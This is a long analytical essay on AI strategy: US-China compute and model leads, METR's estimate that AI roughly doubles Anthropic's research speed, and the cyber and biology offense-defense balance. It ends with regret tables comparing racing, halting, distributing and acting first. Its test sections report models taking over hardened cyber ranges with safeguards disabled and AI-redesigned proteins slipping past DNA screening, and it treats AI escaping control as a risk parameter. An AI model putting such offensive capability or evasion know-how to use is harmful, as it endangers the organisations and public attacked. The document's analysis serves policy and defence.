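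That left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three seemed to be running, judging partly by the moving cooling fans in the images. From Huawei's sales over time, Cottier and Bye estimated that these three held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison, so Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

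The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the top of that range in early 2028, after two more buildings open.

The national gap is smaller than the gap between these two sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Parrack puts the ratio at 9 to 1.

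But Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, puts their rented foreign capacity at about 1 million H100s in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply that China itself had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so renting may have added about 50% to that. The 2027 projection predates the American rule on remote access, which could cut off much of this supply.

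The gap in chips will probably last longer than the gap in models. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which would give it about 100 times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Its main hope for making each chip much better is stacking circuits vertically, and the first Ascend chip built that way isn't due until 2030.

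### Better models or more of them

A country has a capability lead if its best model is better than anyone else's. It has a lead in usable power if it can get more done with AI than anyone else can. That depends on how good its models are, how many copies it can run, and how many businesses, laboratories and military units have learned to use them.

Parrack argues that America's multiyear lead in computing power matters more than its lead of a few months in research. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China then has 0.5 units left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

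This kind of lead is also harder to steal, because a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't get the chips to run millions of copies of it.

Nine times as many AI workers won't make a country nine times as powerful, though. Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests that a country gains little from machines its businesses haven't learned to use. American chips also belong to competing companies with customers to serve. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power when the United States couldn't. At a ratio of 9 to 1, a laboratory with a tenth of America's computing power would have slightly less than China as a whole. The number of copies also hardly matters for some purposes, such as attacking a power grid, if one copy of a model can find a way in.

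### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the speed of progress comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

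The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

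Much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, the estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped people judge whether Anthropic would use a lead carefully.

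Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when capabilities are advancing, or the company expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that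 those models had already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document published a day earlier, in which the company said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is going. An expectation is weaker evidence than a measurement, but a company that waited to measure the progress would learn of it late.

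### Researchers and experiments

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. Training power hasn't grown unusually fast, so the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by a factor of four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which could raise the factor to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

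Her colleague Kwa (2026) started from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as large in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree.

The alarming possibility is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

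Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test would want to give them more computers to test them on. METR is confident that faster growth in training power didn't cause the speed-up, but the computing power used for experiments is a separate quantity. In the formula he uses,

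software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. Suppose progress has doubled compared with its old trend. If *C* stayed on trend, *L* must have risen about 3.5 times. If *C* doubled as well, *L* only needed to double, and the credit splits 55 to 45. If *C* rose more than about 2.2 times, labour gets less than half the credit. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is below 50%.

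The same formula implies that a shortage of computing power would slow the loop but not stop it. With *C* fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. But the formula assumes that extra researchers can always make up for missing experiments. If every idea needs a real test, additional AI researchers would eventually contribute nothing, however clever they were.

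*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed the details on this and some other subjects. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". METR's measurements concern tasks with clear answers. AI may be improving more slowly at choosing which experiment is worth running, which is a messier task.

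Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours on the same measure, up from five for the previous leader. The test has too few long tasks to give a precise estimate, and the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

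### What the numbers do to each strategy

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of one to three years, or a few months if takeoff was fast enough. The United States has a lead of a few months, so the case for racing now depends on how fast AI progresses. If the pace of progress quadruples again, a six-month lead will equal four years of progress at the old pace, and the case for racing will look much stronger than it does today. If the pace stays near its current level, the leader will be only modestly better than its rival. Trump's statement that the United States is "leading by a lot" is true of chips but doubtful for models.

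A leader has more room to slow down than the capability gap suggests. The earlier calculation limited a leader acting alone to no more safety time than its original lead, but it assumed that both sides had the same top speed. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could slow to about 53% of full speed and keep its lead indefinitely.

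Even if American laboratories are much faster, their lead is still only months, partly because followers can copy them. An American laboratory that slowed down while copying was still easy would probably lose its lead much as calculated earlier. Parrack therefore wants the United States to use some of the time it gains to protect its laboratories from spies.

There is little evidence for acting first, which requires an overwhelming lead. Several developers are within a year of the front-runner, and a country with nine times as many chips as its rival would still face that rival's missiles.

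Horinger offers supporters of a halt some encouragement, because outsiders found the site and estimated its size without anyone's permission. But satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, and the top of the estimated range is about four times the bottom. If Tadepalli is right, limiting computing power for research would slow AI considerably, which would help with both a halt and pacing. But rapid progress leaves less time to negotiate either one.

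The next two rounds of Chinese models should provide good evidence of how durable AI leads are, because their makers will have less access to rented chips and American models. If the gap widens in both months and index points, Chinese laboratories were relying heavily on that access, and the American lead is more durable than it looked. If the gap stays around six months, a follower can stay that close with a fraction of the chips, and the United States has little lead to rely on, whether it races or slows down alone.

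The most informative test of speed would be for a company to hold its research computing power steady for several months and let evaluators publish whether progress kept accelerating. If it did, AI labour would be driving the acceleration, and a shortage of experiments wouldn't stop it soon. Companies are unlikely to volunteer, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant even to share figures on how much of their research AI does. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

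METR could also repeat its measurement in a year, preferably at several companies. If the rate were still close to twice the old one, that would suggest that experiments or harder problems were limiting the loop. A rate of four times or more would suggest that the loop was compounding. A rise to 2.5 would be weak evidence either way, because the present estimate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

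## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Lead and speed determine how long defenders have before attackers get equally capable AI. The third variable, the offense-defense balance, determines what defenders can do with that time. Much of the dispute over open weights also depends on this balance.

### Why there is no single balance

Contests between attackers and defenders differ within cybersecurity as well as between software and biology. An article from the Belfer Center argues that the balance between offense and defense is only meaningful for specific operations with specific goals, between specific adversaries. A criminal who wants a ransom from any hospital can try thousands and pick the weakest, while a spy who wants one laboratory's files has to get into that laboratory, however well it is guarded.

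People also use the term for different outcomes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose AI makes break-ins at hospitals five times as common, but also lets hospitals restore their systems in an hour instead of a month. Attackers have gained if we count break-ins, but defenders have if we count days without working computers.

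The balance changes over time too. A newly discovered flaw can help attackers until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. After that, the software is safer than it was before the discovery. An AI that finds thousands of flaws at once might therefore help attackers for months but leave software safer for years afterward.

### When both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of their examples, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, but a wall twice as long closes the gap. In 1940, Germany got past France's Maginot Line by going through Belgium. France hadn't extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France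 might have done better.

They find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, at random and independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. As the defender gets close to finding every flaw, fewer are left for the attacker. If both sides make equal effort, the defender is worst off when each has found half the flaws. Better tools have the same effect as more effort, so AI that finds flaws could help attackers first and defenders later.

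Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because AI may also increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. If both ran the same tool and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would know of none that the defender had missed. But if programmers add flaws in new code faster than anyone finds them, the defender never gets a complete list, which favors the attacker.

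The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but somebody still has to repair it. Suppose the defender repairs only a share *r* of the flaws it finds before attackers can use them. The number of usable flaws becomes *A* × (*N* − *rD*) / *N*. For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
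| Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | 16 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| If it repairs three-quarters | 17 | 28 | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| If it repairs half | 18 | 32 | 42 | 48 | 50 |

If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, the later phase that favours defence never arrives, and every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant in practice only if companies invest in defence, which many small organisations don't do.

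### From a weak network to a hardened one

The best evidence on how well AI can attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the range's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

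AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, and the models had to take control of the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

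| | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Weak | Strong, but nobody responding to alarms |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

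*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several features of the test that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.

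The missing defenders may be the most important of these. US government testers simulated attacks on a water facility and a government organisation, and got into both. The water facility quickly noticed and shut them out, but the government organisation failed to act on its alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). An organisation with an alert security team has plenty of time to stop an AI that works for 15 hours.

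Other features made Zero Energy harder than many real targets. It had no employees to deceive, no forgotten old machines, and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. The result therefore doesn't measure the chance of breaking into a typical company, but it makes it hard to argue that good configuration alone will keep these models out.

Models still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

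Criminals can't normally use the best closed models with the safeguards off, so it matters a great deal how far open models lag behind. In July, AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter lag holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the spring or early summer of 2027. But AISI warned that the measurement didn't predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

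### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders have used the same kind of AI since April, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. By May, Anthropic and these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before.

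Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and security experts checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

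The count was low partly because the usual period for repairs is 90 days. But the backlog kept growing. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record in November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes since September.

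Comparing 217 with 37,966 exaggerates the failure, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. But 217 is still less than 4% of the 6,000 that people had reviewed by October. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record also leaves out what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners quietly fix in their own products. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it wouldn't release (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). His complaint is fair, because outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws still exist.

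The speed of repair seems to depend largely on who owns the code. Companies using a public Anthropic model on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than volunteers patched in months. In the formula, *r* may be close to 1 for Mozilla but may be well below a half for many volunteer projects. So the same AI could help defenders of Firefox and attackers of a neglected program that thousands of companies use.

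A repair also protects nobody until users install it. Publishing one can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks have not yet risen as much as the tests might suggest. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerability discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Meanwhile, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month.

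Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to closed ones. AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, so the organisations most at risk were those that had neglected basic security.

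This evidence supports both sides of the argument about open weights. Criminals are using open models, as supporters of restriction feared, but they are exploiting flaws that defenders could already have fixed. The reports also give more evidence about AI's role in attacks than about total harm. If criminals use AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while losses barely change.

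Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more for now, because they can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses very little if their agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could shut down its own wards. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* adds that many organisations have relied on skilled attackers being too scarce to target them, and AI could end that scarcity.

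Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that some attackers may be held back by fear of retaliation rather than lack of skill, in which case automating part of their work won't lead to many more attacks. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI helps attackers more than defenders in the short run when systems are poorly maintained. The evidence is more encouraging for organisations that control their own code, repair it quickly and respond to alarms.

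### Biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern depends on the defender being safe wherever it has full coverage. This is roughly true once a flaw is repaired, but knowing that a virus is dangerous protects nobody until there is a vaccine or treatment and people have received it. Having better AI than the attacker may not be enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

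Attackers have to carry out difficult laboratory work, and researchers have tested whether AI helps novices with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with 153 participants in the summer of 2025. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference of about one person.

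The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI could have helped substantially or hindered slightly.

AI helped much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI may therefore supply knowledge more easily than practical skill. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so the small effect in the laboratory is only limited reassurance about the models of late 2026.

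DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences before making them, is a defence that can be improved relatively quickly. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful. Updates don't help with suppliers that don't screen, and many countries don't require screening.

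Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that users might be able to undo it with further training.

Biology therefore seems more dangerous than software once an attacker can do the laboratory work. Researchers still know little about how much easier AI has made that work, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model can't safely assume that the 2025 trial settles the question.

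### Measuring the balance itself

Capability tests mostly measure what an attacker can do against a defender who doesn't respond. A company could also pay $168 to have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its own network, then close the route it found. The same test result could therefore be good or bad for defenders, depending on how much the repairs cost and whether the company makes them before an attacker uses the route.

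AISI could test this fairly directly by giving a defending model a fixed budget to improve Zero Energy, letting another model attack it, and then repeating the experiment with both budgets doubled. If attacks succeeded less often at the higher budgets, that would be evidence of the later phase in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Adding human responders to some runs would show how much they matter.

Outside the laboratory, the most useful data would compare how long it takes from the discovery of a flaw until most users have installed the patch with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. Average patching times could mislead, because an average over completed patches leaves out every flaw that nobody has patched. Researchers should also report separate figures for large companies, volunteer projects and small public bodies.

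Records of real incidents would help if they followed the same organisations over several years and included losses, since better detection can raise the number of reported attacks even when the true number is falling. Spending by both sides matters too. If defenders have to triple their budgets to keep losses level while attackers spend the same as before, the balance has shifted towards attackers.

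Incident records will be much less useful in biology, because attacks are so rare that years without one prove little, and a single attack could be catastrophic. Researchers can instead repeat the laboratory trials with current models, send test orders to DNA suppliers, and measure how quickly health authorities detect ordinary outbreaks and produce vaccines for them.

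## Which mistakes cost most, and which can be undone

The evidence on leads, speed and the offense-defense balance is consistent with several regimes, so anyone choosing a strategy now has to ask how bad each mistake would be. Nobody has measured that, so the scores below are assumptions chosen to fit the arguments for and against each strategy. A reader who disagrees with a score can change it and redo the subtraction.

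### Six strategies in four regimes

A score of 0 means a permanent catastrophe, such as human extinction or a dictatorship that never ends. A score of 100 means the world gets powerful AI safely and shares the benefits widely. Each score is an average over possible outcomes, so 50 could mean a mediocre outcome or an even chance of the best and the worst.

In the slow regimes, takeoff lasts years and the nearest rival is a few months behind. In the fast regimes, takeoff lasts a few months and attackers gain more than defenders. A large lead is two years and a small one is three months. "Distribute" means publishing the weights of the best models. "Halt" means attempting an international halt, and its scores allow for some developers continuing anyway. "Secrecy" means guarding the weights and hiding what the models can do. The number in brackets is the regret, the best score in the column minus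 the strategy's own.

| | Slow, defence gains more | Slow, attack gains more | Fast, large lead | Fast, small lead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 (30) | 35 (30) | 70 (10) | 15 (30) | 30 |
| Distribute | 90 (0) | 10 (55) | 30 (50) | 10 (35) | 55 |
| Halt | 45 (45) | 65 (0) | 40 (40) | 45 (0) | 45 |
| Slow down from the lead | 75 (15) | 60 (5) | 80 (0) | 25 (20) | 20 |
| Act first | 10 (80) | 10 (55) | 55 (25) | 5 (40) | 80 |
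| Secrecy | 55 (35) | 55 (10) | 65 (15) | 25 (20) | 35 |

By these scores, the worst mistake is attacking rivals in a slow world where defence gains more, because it risks a war over a danger that defenders could have handled. Distributing powerful AI and attacking rivals tie for second worst when attackers gain more. Slowing down while in the lead has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best strategy in only one regime.

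Acting first with a small lead has the lowest score in the table, but its regret is 40, half the regret of acting first in the slow, defensible world. Halting is the best choice for someone who cares only about the worst possible score, because it never scores below 40.

The low scores in the small-lead column roughly match the results of one formal model. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 75% if laboratories race and 6% if they coordinate, but coordination stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. If they can delay the end of the takeoff by only 12 months, coordination lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best. With a short lead, much of the danger therefore remains even when everyone cooperates. Like the scores in the table, these percentages depend on assumed risks, so they don't confirm the scores.

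### Changing two disputed numbers

People who disagree about AI strategy often disagree about how likely an AI is to escape control. Suppose the chance is higher than assumed in the table, by 40 percentage points for strategies that develop AI at full speed, 20 for slowing down, and zero for a halt. If losing control scores 0, each strategy's scores shrink by 40%, 20% or nothing, respectively. The score for racing with a large lead, for example, drops from 70 to 42.

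The other disputed number is how far anyone can trust the leader. Suppose that a leader who comes out dominant has a 40% chance of abusing its power so badly that the outcome scores 0. This affects the large-lead column for every strategy except distributing and halting. Suppose also that the leader wastes any time it gains by slowing down, so that slowing down does no better than racing in any regime. The largest regrets become:

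| | Original scores | More dangerous AI | Untrustworthy leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| Distribute | 55 | 59 | 55 |
| Halt | 45 | 24 | 45 |
| Slow down from the lead | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Act first | 80 | 59 | 80 |
| Secrecy | 35 | 32 | 35 |

If AI is more dangerous, halting rises from fourth place to first, just ahead of slowing down. Halting overtakes slowing down when the extra chance of losing control at full speed reaches about 38%. Racing falls behind secrecy. The regret of acting first drops from 80 to 59, but only because the alternatives get worse.

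Halting's narrow lead depends on the generous assumption that a halt carries no extra danger. If some developers kept working in secret, giving the halt an extra 10% chance of ending in loss of control, its largest regret would be 28. Slowing down would then be ahead again, with a largest regret of about 21.

If the leader is untrustworthy, slowing down loses its advantage and does no better than racing. The table of largest regrets doesn't show a bigger change in the large-lead regime, where scores used to range from 30 to 80 and now range from 30 to 42, so the choice of strategy matters much less. If the chance of abuse rose above about 43%, halting would be the best strategy in that regime. None of this changes the largest regret of halting or distributing, because their worst mistakes happen in slow regimes, where the leader never becomes dominant.

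Some conclusions hold even when the assumed danger changes a lot. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The answer in his model is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 5%. The choice between halting and slowing down depends more on that chance, because a halt avoids much more of the danger than a slowdown does.

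### What waiting is worth

Two mistakes with the same regret can differ in whether anyone can correct them later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), the classic analysis of such choices, examines whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards. Preserving the area for now keeps both options open and lets people decide later, using whatever they learn in the meantime. Economists call the value of this flexibility quasi-option value.

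A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar problem. Suppose that publishing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 70% chance that defenders gain more from the model, which is worth 40, and a 30% chance that attackers do, which costs 60. The expected values are:

publish now: 10 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 20

decide in a year, having learned nothing: 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10

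decide in a year, knowing who gains more: 0.7 × 40 = 28

A company that compared only the first two would publish now, but if it expects to find out who gains more, it does better to wait. The quasi-option value is 28 − 10 = 18, which equals the expected loss the company avoids by not publishing in the bad case.

Waiting isn't always right, though. If the first year's benefit were above 18, the company should publish immediately, even though it couldn't take the weights back. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that irreversibility lowers the value of an action without ruling it out. If a year's delay would teach the company nothing, the quasi-option value is zero. The OECD likewise lists the chance of learning more as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

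Fisher and Hanemann also concede an important exception. If people can learn about an action only by taking it, the case for doing some of it gets stronger. An oil company, for example, has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Amodei's argument that researchers learned little from the models of 2023 is similar, since it implies that somebody had to build more capable models before researchers could learn much during a pause. But it gives much less support to publishing such models than to building them in a laboratory, where the developer can still shut them down.

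In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and that can never scale back down. Going slowly delays the benefits but preserves the option of stopping later. They prove that a speed limit that changes with the evidence gives a regulator the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately knows. Their model has no rival firm outside the regulator's reach, so no one loses a lead by waiting.

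Time can also make a technology safer, which is a separate benefit from learning whether it is safe. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the value of pausing for a month is

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of standing still for that month with the current model. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a month at the start of an 18-month takeoff is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, on a scale where the total danger is 1.386. The value falls over time and turns negative at about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead. If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and a pause only adds risk.

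Pausing at the wrong time can add fairly little risk. In one of Gan's cases, safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, but half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. A 12-month pause then works best at about month nine, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, but pausing at the start still cuts it to 30%.

### What can be taken back

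Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. If a halt in AI development delays a cure for a disease, the people who die of it in the meantime cannot be brought back. Their deaths should count toward the size of the loss. When comparing strategies, though, it is more useful to ask whether a government or company that discovers its mistake can still do what it should have done.

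Whether a mistake can be undone is usually a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, distinguishes effects that fade once people stop causing them from effects that people can actively reverse. The effects of publishing a model's weights do neither, but a company that only sells access can cut it off, which can change the best decision. In the example above, suppose that cutting off customers quickly would reduce the loss in the bad case from 60 to 20. If selling access brings the same benefits as publishing, selling access now is worth 10 + 28 − 6 = 32, more than the 28 from waiting.

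An attack on a rival is as final as publishing weights. The attacker can stop bombing and pay for repairs, but it can't undo retaliation or restore the rival's belief that inspectors are safe to admit. A leader that holds back, by contrast, can usually still attack next month, though perhaps with a worse chance of success. Attacking and publishing also have the two highest regrets in the original table.

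Governments can lift a halt, but that recovers only some of what they lost. If takeoff is slow and defence gains more than offence, halting has a regret of 45, mostly because the benefits of AI arrive late. Governments that noticed the mistake early and resumed work might reduce that to 15. If takeoff is fast and the lead is large, halting has a regret of 40, mainly because developers who didn't stop take the lead, and resuming work doesn't bring it back. Resuming early would therefore reduce halting's largest regret only from 45 to 40.

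A developer that slows down alone can speed up again, but it may not regain its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader whose rival starts six months behind can pause completely for about 12 months before losing its lead. If it resumes later than that, it has to overtake a rival that may not pause in turn.

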